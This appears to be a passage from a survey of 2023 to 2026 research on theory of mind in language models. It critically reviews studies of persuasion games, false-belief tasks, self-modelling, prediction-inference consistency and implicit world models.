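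The problem was still under study in October, when *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examined it using SimpleToM and three other sets of questions. The gap varies so much between language models that it is unlikely to be an inherent limit of the technology.

### Persuading without finding out

Using what someone believes is harder if you first have to find it out. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a persuasion game that compared people with OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

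The persuader has to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things the target may care about, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows five. Two of the missing facts would win the target over, but the other two would lead it to choose something else, so telling the target everything doesn't work. Revealing six facts at random would succeed only 7.5% of the time, and revealing any other number would succeed less often.

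In the first experiment, the target was a computer program with assigned preferences. It always chose the best proposal given the information it had, and it answered questions honestly but gave no information unless asked. The persuader could see the target's information and preferences in some games and had to ask about them in the others. Two later experiments used human targets, first with assigned preferences and then with their own. The table shows the percentage of games the persuader won.

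| Target | Persuader | Mental states revealed | Mental states hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 65 | 6 |
| Program | People | 22 | 29 |
| Person with assigned preferences | o3 | 66 | 51 |
| Person with assigned preferences | People | 35 | 34 |
| Person with own preferences | o3 | 94 | 43 |
| Person with own preferences | People | 54 | 37 |

To explain the results with the program, Moore and colleagues distinguish two kinds of theory of mind. Someone with a causal theory of mind understands mental states as causes of behaviour, and so can plan to change what people do by changing what they believe. Someone with an associative theory of mind only links cues about mental states to likely behaviour. Moore and colleagues suggest that people have both kinds and that o3 has only the associative kind, which is enough when the game supplies the mental states.

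This seems to underrate what o3 did in the revealed games. The payoffs were randomly selected, so o3 couldn't have memorised which facts to reveal. It had to combine what the target wanted and knew, work out how each new fact would change the target's choice, and withhold the facts that would spoil the plan. Moore and colleagues think o3 could do well with the heuristic that people endorse whichever proposal best satisfies their preferences, but that heuristic is already a small theory of how beliefs and desires lead to choices.

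o3's main weakness was in gathering information before using it. In the hidden games, it asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts on average, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this could be due to limits on planning or memory, or to o3's lack of practice with such an unhelpful partner.

If o3 uses a single internal model of other minds, it should use mental states it learned by asking about as well as ones the game gave it. It could still lose the hidden games by revealing information before it learned what the target knew and wanted. We could test this by looking only at hidden games in which the target had stated both before o3 revealed anything. If o3 won about 65% of those games, its problem would be finding out what the target knows and wants. If it still won only 6%, it would be hard to argue that o3 used the same representation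 in both conditions.

With human targets, o3 did much better in the hidden games, even though it asked fewer questions. When people had assigned preferences, it asked 0.4 questions per hidden game and won 51% of them, but the facts it revealed would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Human targets often volunteered what they wanted, and o3 could also sway them by argument. So persuading people is poor evidence of an internal model of the listener. Winning with such disclosures isn't evidence against one either, because the human persuaders' disclosures in the same experiment would also have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

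### Planning with known beliefs

The hidden games suggest that o3 can't plan over mental states it has to discover, but language models may plan well when they start with all the information. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. To give Sally a false belief, for example, a model might let her see where the chocolate is, send her out and then move the chocolate.

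GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. This fits o3's success in the revealed games. The characters went wherever GPT-5 sent them, and it didn't need to ask them anything.

Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions about a story in which the characters end up with the same beliefs as in the task, which lets us check whether a language model fails both versions of the same tasks. On the 440 false-belief tasks, GPT-5 failed the action version 20% of the time overall, and 27% of the time when it also got the questions wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 53% and 69%. GPT-5's errors on the two versions were therefore almost unrelated, as we would expect if it used separate rules. But the two versions also involve different sequences of events, and the action version requires a plan that achieves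 all the goals at once, so the errors could easily have come from something other than a wrong inference about belief.

The tasks took place in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, and GPT-5's success varied more between them than people's did. Slater and colleagues suggest that language models may therefore lack the single general ability that people seem to have. The evidence for this is weak for false beliefs, because GPT-5's success rates had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across settings, and chance alone could produce that much variation with only 88 tasks per setting.

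### Learning how an opponent plays

Language models can sometimes work out another player's strategy from experience. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models in two games.

One game was rock-paper-scissors, in which the language models saw neutral letters instead of the usual names. The opponents were programs with three levels of sophistication. The simplest ignores the other player's thinking, the next predicts the other player's choices, and the most sophisticated expects the other player to be predicting too. The best response is to reason one level deeper than the opponent. GPT-5 did this against all three and earned more against the more sophisticated ones. People did it reliably only against the simplest.

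In the other game, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Without special instructions, GPT-4.1 chose to work in only 5% of rounds and earned 0.37 points per round. When prompted to predict the employer's choice first, it earned 0.56, about the same as people. Among the strategies that Sohail and colleagues compared, the best fit to its choices changed from repeating whatever had earned points to anticipating how its own choices would influence the employer.

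This looks like the effect of the SimpleToM reminder, where a prompt brings out an ability that the language model doesn't use by default. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with the same prompt, and its predictions about the employer were worse than chance, so its improvement can't have come from understanding the employer better.

A single internal model would explain why GPT-5 adapted so well, but so would behaviour reading. The opponents were programs that responded to the history of play, so GPT-5 could have adapted by learning their patterns. The games also gave it new evidence after every round, whereas o3 had to request its evidence.

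### Modelling others but not oneself

In March 2026, Ackerman found a more surprising gap (*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*). Twenty-eight language models played a text game in which people enter and leave a room and move objects between containers. At the end of each story, the game announces which player will have to name the contents of a container. A right answer earns that player's team one point. Before that player answers, the language model can give up half a point to ask or tell another player what a container holds, or it can pass and lose nothing.

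If the language model's teammate has to answer but someone moved the object while she was out, the language model should tell her. If the language model has to answer and it left the room while other people were still there, it should ask its teammate, because the contents may have changed.

Ten human participants did well at recognising both when a teammate lacked information and when they lacked it themselves. When language models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, those older than GPT-5 performed at chance. Some newer models matched people at recognising a teammate's ignorance, but none did notably better than chance at recognising their own. The best models were nearly perfect at both when they could reason first.

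The language models' successes with teammates seem to involve more than a simple response to the text. Adding more changes in what people knew made the models less accurate, while adding events that didn't affect anyone's knowledge made little consistent difference, as we would expect if the models were tracking knowledge.

The self-knowledge task is flawed because asking isn't always the best move. Asking guarantees a net half point, while passing earns a full point if the object is still there. A player who thinks the object probably hasn't moved should therefore pass, even if she knows she might be wrong. Two control experiments count against this flaw as the main explanation for the models' low accuracy. When Ackerman gave language models a list of what each player knew and kept the payoffs the same, accuracy on the self-knowledge task rose from 53% to 92%. When six language models only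 had to report what players knew, they were right about the teammate 95% of the time but about themselves only 62% of the time.

The comparison between self and teammate is still uneven. The story describes moves that the teammate misses but leaves out those that the language model's own character misses, so the model has to infer from its character's absence that something may have happened. A rule such as "look for a move that this person missed" therefore works for the teammate but finds nothing for the model's character. A fairer test would have both the teammate and the model's character leave while others stayed behind, then ask what each knows.

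A language model with a single internal model of *other* minds could still fail the self-knowledge task, because that internal model needn't include the language model itself. If it had a single model of minds in general, it should pass, since anyone outside the room can miss what happens inside. If language models passed the fairer test for teammates but failed it for themselves, that would be good evidence that they lack a single model of minds in general.

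The same study found a gap like the one in SimpleToM between inferring a belief and using it. The six language models correctly identified a mistaken teammate's belief 99.7% of the time. But without reasoning first, language models often told a teammate what was in a container when she already had it right and didn't need their help.

### Claiming to have a mind

Safety training makes chatbots less likely to claim that they are conscious or have feelings. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (March 2026), Kim, Street and colleagues investigated whether it also affects how chatbots reason about other people. They tested three small language models before and after an intervention that largely removed the effects of safety training.

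Afterwards, the language models rated themselves 2.1 points higher on being conscious, on a scale from 0 to 10, and 2.4 points higher on having a soul. They also attributed more of a mind to robots, animals and the ocean. But their accuracy on SimpleToM rose by only 0.75 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.75). On a test that includes questions about beliefs about beliefs, accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points. That change wasn't significant either (p = 0.063), but the data are compatible with a drop of almost nine points, so a moderate effect on harder questions is still possible.

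Having a single internal model of other minds doesn't imply that these scores will change together. The model has to represent how beliefs and desires lead to actions, but it can do that without specifying which things have beliefs and desires. Someone who thinks the ocean is conscious and someone who doesn't can both predict that Sally will look in the basket.

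## Testing whether predictions and inferences agree

SimpleToM tests predictions of what people will do based on what they know. Muchovej and colleagues also had GPT-4o infer people's beliefs and desires from their actions. They used two settings with supposedly the same structure, which let them test coherence, abstractness and consistency together.

### Fruit and films

In the first setting, ContainerWorld, Jason stands in the corner of a room. A closed box is within reach, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away in the opposite corner. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, which may be wrong. He likes apples, oranges or both. There are nine combinations of beliefs, three possible desires and nine combinations of actual contents, which gives 243 situations. For each one, GPT-4o had to predict which container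 Jason would open.

In the second setting, MovieWorld, a man at a foreign film festival chooses between a two-hour film that starts in 5 minutes and another that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or an action-romance. Waiting replaces walking and genres replace fruit, so every situation in ContainerWorld has exactly one counterpart here.

In a draft paper, Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of a rule-based model of human judgment, which combines beliefs, desires and costs. The model predicts that Jason will go to the basket only if he thinks that the box contains nothing he likes and that the basket contains something he likes. They also compared GPT-4o with simpler versions of the model that ignore some of this information. The table gives the percentage of situations in which GPT-4o agreed with four of these models.

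| What the rule-based model uses | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and costs | 87.2 | 60.1 |
| Desires and costs | 65.8 | 49.0 |
| Costs only (always the box or the earlier film) | 74.1 | 45.3 |
| Beliefs and desires | 28.0 | 25.1 |

The full model fits best in both settings. Muchovej and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o may be coherent. But the full model predicts "box" 85% of the time, so a language model that always answered "box" would agree with it almost as often as GPT-4o did.

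The percentages also let us work out how often GPT-4o agreed with the full model on each kind of situation, which is more informative.

| GPT-4o's prediction | Full model predicts the box or earlier film | Full model predicts the basket or later film |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 178 | 2 |
| Basket | 29 | 34 |
| Earlier film | 110 | 0 |
| Later film | 97 | 36 |

GPT-4o predicted that Jason would cross the room in 34 of the 36 situations where the full model did, so it wasn't just favouring the box. With the films, it predicted the later one in all 36 situations where the full model did, and in 47% of the others. In all 97 disagreements about the films, therefore, GPT-4o predicted that the man would wait for the later film, while the full model predicted that he would go to the earlier one. This suggests that GPT-4o used beliefs and desires in both settings, but gave little weight to the inconvenience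 of waiting.

### Whether the two settings are equivalent

If GPT-4o applied one abstract model of minds in both settings, its answers in ContainerWorld should predict its answers in MovieWorld. Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations close to 1. They found these:

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between settings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
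| Beliefs, given desires and the action | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Beliefs and desires, given the action | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |
| Desires, given beliefs and the action | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |

They conclude that GPT-4o may have something like an abstract representation of beliefs, but not of mental states in general.

We should expect a correlation near 1 only if waiting 85 minutes is equivalent to walking fifty steps, which isn't clear. Someone at a festival might welcome the time to have dinner first. Three hypothetical reasoners could all think that people go where they believe they'll find what they want, and that people avoid unnecessary walking. The first also thinks that people avoid waiting, and her predictions in the two settings correlate perfectly. The second thinks that waiting doesn't matter, so she gives even odds whenever the man expects to like both films equally, and her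 correlation is 0.77. The third thinks that people slightly prefer the later film when the two are equally good, and her correlation is only 0.17. Each reasoner uses a single theory of mind in both settings. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.48 falls within their range, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4o used two different theories.

The films also differ from the fruit in that a man who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of an action-romance, so he might sensibly wait for a pure action film. In the matching ContainerWorld situation, a man who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a box that contains both, so he would have no reason to cross the room. This difference affects 18 of the 243 situations.

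The questions were also worded differently. Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the prompts in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, a short earlier report on the same tests. One question is "Which container would John take fruit from?" and the other is "Which screening should Alex go to?" The second sounds like a request for advice, and good advice would depend on what is really showing, which the prompt reveals. But GPT-4o probably didn't often interpret it that way, because it chose the later film in all 36 situations where Alex's beliefs called for it, whatever was really showing.

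The correlation of 0.18 for desires is harder to explain by differences in the inconvenience of waiting, because those should also have affected the inferences about beliefs. GPT-4o may have assumed that most people like both apples and oranges but have a favourite kind of film. If so, its assumptions about people's tastes differed, but it could still have used the same principles to connect tastes with actions. The study can't separate these possibilities.

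Muchovej and colleagues report no human answers in either setting. They built the rule-based model to give matching answers in both, but people's answers might not match. Adults are inconsistent even on the nearly identical trials of the director task, so their answers in the two settings may not reach a correlation near 1.

### Working back from an action

The consistency tests avoid the comparison between walking and waiting, because they compare GPT-4o's predictions with its own inferences in the same setting.

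Suppose Jason likes apples, dislikes oranges and believes there are apples in the basket. A system predicts that he will cross the room with probability 0.9 if he believes the box holds only oranges, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Before Jason crosses the room, the system assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of his three possible beliefs about the box, including the belief that it holds only oranges.

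Imagine 300 men in Jason's position. A hundred of them think that the box holds only oranges, and 90 of those cross the room. Of the other 200, 20 cross. So 90 of the 110 men who cross think that the box holds only oranges, or 82%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

(0.9 × 1/3) / (0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3) = 0.82

If Jason had opened the box instead, the probability would have dropped to 0.05.

This calculation, called Bayesian inversion, turns a system's predictions into the inferences the system should make if it uses the same model for both. Muchovej and colleagues inverted GPT-4o's predictions and compared the results with the inferences it actually made.

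The result also depends on the prior, which is the probability of each belief before the action. If only one man in ten thought the box held just oranges, the answer would be 0.5 instead of 0.82. A system that answered 0.3 could therefore be consistent, but only if its prior was below 5%. The study's questions to GPT-4o covered actions, beliefs and desires, but not how likely each belief or desire was before the character acted, so some of the disagreement could come from a mismatch in priors.

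Muchovej and colleagues also used a looser test, the validity check, which doesn't require the system to follow Bayes' theorem. They took the mental states that GPT-4o inferred from an action and looked up what it predicted someone with those mental states would do. If the prediction matched the original action, the inference passed, however confident GPT-4o was. For example, if GPT-4o inferred from Jason going to the basket that he thought the box was full of oranges, the inference passed as long as GPT-4o also predicted that a man with this belief would go to the basket.

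### Mixed results on consistency

On the Bayesian test, GPT-4o's inferences in ContainerWorld did not correlate positively with the inverted predictions. In MovieWorld, the correlation was 0.57 for desires, 0.13 for beliefs and desires together, and 0.03 for beliefs.

The next table gives the percentage of inferences that passed the validity check. The last column is the highest score the full rule-based model could get in ContainerWorld if every case counted.

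| What GPT-4o inferred | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld | Highest possible for the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 77.6 | 81.1 | 83 |
| Desires | 57.6 | 83.5 | 72 |
| Both together | 55.6 | 88.9 | 100 |

An inference that ignored the action would pass about 50% of the time, because each of the two actions appeared in half of the test cases and any guess about Jason's mental states would lead to only one of them.

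Even a perfectly consistent reasoner can't always score near 100%, as Muchovej and colleagues expected, because some cases asked GPT-4o to explain an action that makes no sense. If Jason thinks that both containers hold only apples, then under the full model he never crosses the room, whatever he likes, so no answer about his desires could pass the check. The true limits may be a little higher than the table shows, because Muchovej and colleagues seem to have left some cases out. There were 162 cases about desires, and 57.6% of 162 isn't a whole number.

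Every action fits some combination of beliefs and desires, so 100% is a fair standard when testing the two together. GPT-4o passed 10 of 18 cases in ContainerWorld, about what guessing would give, and 16 of 18 in MovieWorld.

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are "unrelated". That fits most of the ContainerWorld results but not the MovieWorld ones, where GPT-4o was well above chance on all three validity checks and its inferences about desires tracked its predictions fairly well. It was more consistent in MovieWorld even though its predictions looked less human there. The consistency check may have been easier in that setting. GPT-4o predicted the later film in more than half of the situations, which means that many different mental states could explain that choice.

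ContainerWorld is the best evidence in the study against a single internal model. GPT-4o predicted Jason's trips to the basket almost perfectly when given his beliefs and desires. But when given such a trip, it often failed to infer beliefs and desires that would have led it to predict the trip.

### Probabilities of words and of events

The correlations use the probability that GPT-4o gave to the word "box" as its probability that Jason would choose the box. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that the two shouldn't be treated as the same, because developers train language models for purposes that call for different probabilities over words. If Jason has a 70% chance of choosing the box, a language model trained to give the best answer should say "box" every time, since that is the best single guess. The word's probability would then be close to 100%.

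This could make a consistent system fail the Bayesian test. In Jason's case, suppose the system's real estimates are 0.9 and 0.1, but it gives the word "basket" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Inverting the word probabilities gives 0.98 instead of 0.82. This affects the validity check less, because that check only requires the right action.

Muchovej and colleagues also acknowledge that their method overestimates the probability of words split into multiple tokens, such as "dislikes", which GPT-4o produces as "dis" and "likes". They doubt that this affected their conclusions much, since it applied to both settings. Their method works only on language models whose developers reveal token probabilities, which excluded Claude 3.5. Even OpenAI reveals them only for the 20 most likely tokens, according to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025).

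Wagner and Abend recommend asking the language model to state its probabilities in its answer. An experimenter would first have to check that the stated probabilities make sense together. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does this by asking for the probabilities of related events and looking for contradictions, such as when the probabilities of all the possible outcomes don't add up to one. It asks for them in separate conversations and then again in a single one. For a test of theory of mind, separate conversations would be more informative, because in a single conversation the language model might adjust its inference to match its earlier prediction.

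### One language model from 2024

In November 2024, Muchovej and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. The model had to answer in a fixed format, without working through the problem first. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on a newer language model.

The conference abstract by Muchovej and colleagues limits its conclusion to GPT-4o, but their full paper extends it to current language models in general. They acknowledge testing only one model and say they expect others to perform similarly. Two years later, results from one model are a weak basis for a general claim. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable language models update their probabilities on new evidence more consistently with Bayes' theorem. That study didn't test reasoning about other minds, but it gives some reason to expect such models to do better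 on the Bayesian test.

A reasoning model might also do the inversion explicitly. Before answering, it could predict what Jason would do under each possible belief and compare those predictions with what he did. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) splits this procedure into two parts. A language model estimates how likely each action is under each hypothesis about someone's preferences, and an ordinary calculation then applies Bayes' rule. The calculation guarantees that the combined system is consistent, even if the language model isn't. A reasoning model that reliably did both steps itself would deserve more credit, because it would be reusing its own predictions to explain behaviour.

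### Histories that lead to the same state

Muchovej and colleagues expected other language models to fail partly because of *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). That study tests for a single model of the world by checking whether a neural network treats different histories alike when they lead to the same situation. It does not compare predictions with inferences.

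Vafa and colleagues consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game. The network is given only sequences, such as lists of moves. They define the network as having recovered the world if, after every possible history, it allows exactly the continuations that the rules allow. It must then allow the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same state. If two histories lead to different states, it must allow at least one continuation after one history but not after the other.

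One of the earlier tests for a world model checks whether the network's next step is legal. Vafa and colleagues show that this test can be misleading, using a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A network that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Two different boards can go hundreds of turns before their legal moves differ.

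They therefore use two measures:

- **Compression.** Take two histories that lead to the same state. The network should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** Take two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the real differences between their continuations that the network recognises, and precision is the share of the differences it makes that are real.

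A network that allowed everything after every history would score perfectly on compression but fail on distinction, so a network has to do well on both.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes that allowed for varying traffic, and a third from random routes. All three could give directions for new trips, and the first found the shortest route 97% of the time. The last column of the table shows how often each network still reached the destination by legal turns when the experimenters replaced 10% of its turns with random legal ones.

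| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the third network's directions. Some streets had impossible orientations, and others passed over neighbouring streets. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those directions was much closer to the real one.

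The networks trained on shortest routes look like collections of rules that work for normal trips and fail when something unexpected happens. The network trained on random routes is harder to classify because it failed to identify half of the pairs of histories that led to the same state, yet handled detours almost perfectly. So a system may not need a fully unified model to be robust.

Neural networks don't always fail these tests. Vafa and colleagues also examined two networks that play the board game Othello. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, while the one trained on artificially generated games scored 0.98 and was near-perfect on distinction. So a network can learn a unified model from sequences alone, at least when the training data are varied enough. The study gives less reason to expect every language model to fail than Muchovej and colleagues suggest.

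Vafa and colleagues tested language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored 0.21 on compression, which tests whether a model makes the same judgments after two sets of clues that leave the same seating arrangements possible. GPT-4 judged up to five further statements after each set, and even one disagreement between the two sets of judgments failed the pair. If it had misjudged one statement in six at random, it would have scored about 0.20, so the low score could come from scattered mistakes instead of two separate ways of representing the same arrangement.

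### How a network extends what it learns

In the follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues studied how trained networks generalise from a small amount of new information. For example, they gave each Othello position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network briefly on 100 labelled examples. If the network represents games by the positions they reach, it should give the same label to different games that reach the same position.

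A standard network trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 out of 1 on treating identical positions alike, while the same kind of network with no Othello training scored 0.71. The trained networks tended to confuse different positions that had the same legal moves, as if they had kept only the information needed to predict the next move.

When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to identify which colour had more pieces, the one already trained on Othello got 96% right, compared with 75% for the one without that training. It must have learned something about the board that was useful for a new task, even if that didn't amount to one clean representation.

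In the best-known example from Vafa and colleagues, a network learned to predict the positions of planets almost perfectly. They then trained it to predict the force of gravity on the planets and searched for the formula that best described its answers in each of five samples of solar systems. The formula was different for each sample, and none was Newton's law.

They also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's path and ten values of the force on it, and asked for the remaining force values. Most of the answers were poor. However, the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the models may have encoded Newton's law but failed to apply it.

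These results suggest how a language model might end up with an incomplete model of minds. If two mental states usually lead to the same next sentence in its training text, it may not learn to tell them apart. It could then predict ordinary behaviour very well but fail on a story in which the two states lead to different actions.

### Two stories, one belief

The same approach could test whether a language model has a shared representation of belief. Two stories correspond to two histories, and what Sally believes at the end corresponds to the state. In each of these stories, Anne moves the chocolate from the basket to the box:

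- **Story A.** Sally watches Anne move it.
- **Story B.** Sally is away, and Anne phones Sally to tell her about the move.
- **Story C.** Sally is away, and Anne phones Ben to tell him about the move.

Sally ends up with the same belief in stories A and B, though the events are different. Stories B and C are almost identical in wording, but in C she still thinks the chocolate is in the basket. A language model that represents her belief should group B with A, while one that relies on surface cues is more likely to group B with C.

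After each story, an experimenter would ask, in separate conversations, where Sally will look, what she will tell a friend, and whether she will be surprised to find the basket empty. The compression score is how often the answers match between A and B, and the distinction score is how often they differ in the right way between B and C. Neither score requires knowing the language model's token probabilities or deciding how many steps are equivalent to an hour's wait.

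Language models sometimes change their answers when only the wording changes, so the experimenter also needs two versions of story B that differ only in wording. If the answers differ between those versions 5% of the time and between A and B 6% of the time, the language model is treating the two routes to the belief alike. If the answers to A and B instead differ 25% of the time, the model is treating the two routes differently.

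A harder problem is that Sally's state of mind differs slightly between A and B. If Ben later tells her that Anne has been lying all day, she should doubt the phone call but not what she saw. Board positions don't have this problem, because what can happen next doesn't depend on how the players reached the position. The compression questions should therefore depend only on where Sally thinks the chocolate is. The news about Anne would make a good distinction test, because Sally's two states of mind lead to the same answers until she hears it and different answers afterward.

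The test can't show that the shared state is a belief, because the rule "where the chocolate was when Sally was last in the room, plus anything people have told her since" sorts the three stories the same way as a belief would. Adding a cue that the rule doesn't cover could make it less plausible. For example, in a new version of the story, Anne puts a blue flag in the window when the chocolate is in the box, and Sally, who knows this, sees the flag on her way home. If a language model represents what Sally believes, the flag should change all three answers, as the peephole changed two of the ravens' habits.

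## Altered tests and training experiments

The blue flag is one alteration to a familiar story, and researchers have tested language models with many others. An experimenter can change surface cues, such as which place a story mentions first, without changing anyone's beliefs or the right answers. She can also change a few words that affect what somebody believes and leave the rest of the story alone. Both kinds of change should cause errors in a system that relies on a heuristic, but not in one that works out beliefs from what people see and hear.

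### Early passes

The best-known early success comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023). In an earlier version of that paper, GPT-3.5 solved 90% of new false-belief tasks. Half of the tasks resembled the Sally-Anne story, and the other half involved a container with the wrong label. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate.

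After criticism from reviewers, Kosinski revised the stories and added three true-belief controls to each. In one, Sam opens the bag and looks; in another, the label is correct; and in the third, a cousin phones to tell her about the popcorn. Kosinski also ran every story with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. He counted a task as solved only if the language model answered all 16 resulting questions correctly.

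GPT-3.5 fell to 60% on the revised stories and to 20% once the controls counted, which is below the average for three-year-olds. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-olds, although studies of children usually score more leniently. The strict scoring also makes low results hard to interpret, because a language model that got 90% of the questions right, with its errors scattered at random, would solve only about 19% of the tasks.

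Scores on the two types of task correlated at 0.98 across 11 language models, which Kosinski took as a sign of a single underlying ability. But the smaller and older models solved no tasks of either type, and among the rest, larger and more capable models generally scored higher on both. So two tests of reading comprehension might have correlated about as strongly.

Kosinski took more care than most to avoid testing memory. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021, and the language models' training data ended before September 2021. This rules out recall of those stories, but not recall of their plot. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) compared a story about a bottle of beer with one about a computer's hard drive and found that they matched almost phrase by phrase. They also found that language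 models tended to do better on older collections of theory-of-mind questions, which have had more time to get into training data. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included test questions from BIG-bench, a large public collection.

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, accept that Kosinski's controls exclude simple heuristics, but ask for further controls, like those in animal studies, to rule out associative learning.

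### The transparent bag

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered two of Kosinski's stories in four ways each. GPT-3.5 had passed both originals. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The table gives the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to the wrong answer about what the character thinks.

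| Alteration | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes it | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | first container | 94% |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box | basket | 97% |
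| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% |

In the last alteration, the rule "answer with the place where the object was when this character was last in the room" gives the right answer for Mark, because he was there when the cat went into the box. GPT-3.5's answer instead fits the cruder rule "answer with the place where it was first put". But when Ullman asked where Mark would *look*, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of only 54%. Both answers should depend on the same belief, so their probabilities should not have differed so much.

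GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to irrelevant formatting. With the transparent bag, it usually gave the right answer to a second question, about which food Sam loves eating, but an extra space between two sentences made the wrong answer more likely.

Some of the alterations are less clear than they look. All four versions of the cat story still end with the statement that the character doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. This strongly suggests that he is wrong, and it fits awkwardly with a phone call telling him what was about to happen.

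Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions but fails completely on 213 × 261, we don't conclude that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply. Kosinski replied that eight examples built from two of the 40 tasks can't show how often a language model fails, and that GPT-3.5 might not have understood transparency. Both have a point. A wrong answer is strong evidence when a particular rule predicts it, as in the question about Mark, but an experimenter needs many such answers to show that a language model relies on the rule.

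Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's alterations to all of Kosinski's stories where they fitted. In the stories about moved objects, GPT-4 got 97.5% right on the originals, 83.3% when somebody told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the other person. It got 0% when the containers were transparent or the object was on them instead of in them.

An older OpenAI model, from January 2022, did better than GPT-4 on three of these alterations, scoring 93.8% on the other-person version, 66.7% on the transparent-container version and 71.4% on the "on" version. The character's belief is true in all of these stories, so a language model that tends to answer with the object's real location can get them right without understanding people better. GPT-4 may have replaced this tendency with one towards answering as if the belief were false, much as children pass the true-belief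 control at three and fail it at five.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a language model might learn to expect characters to be mistaken. People rarely write down the obvious, so few stories describe someone finding an object where they can see it. Training to follow instructions may also encourage language models to treat every detail as important, including a label that nobody needs to read. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a language model that fails one theory-of-mind task doesn't have theory of mind in general. This standard is too strict, because many adults would fail to meet it on the director task.

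### Seeing and recognising

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tried to find the missing step. They took 14 stories about a transparent, wrongly labelled container and added one piece of information at a time. They then collected 20 answers to each version, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
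|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She recognises what the label says instead | not tested | 27% |
| She visualises what is inside instead | not tested | 56% |

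Keller and Eisenmann take these results to mean that many of the errors came from a poor grasp of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. A language model trained only on text has no experience of seeing through a plastic bag. But stating the physical fact that anyone can see inside the bag made no difference, while stating that the character recognised the contents helped most. Pi and colleagues regard the step from looking to recognising as arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. This seems right, since any theory of how people form beliefs must include how they learn things by looking.

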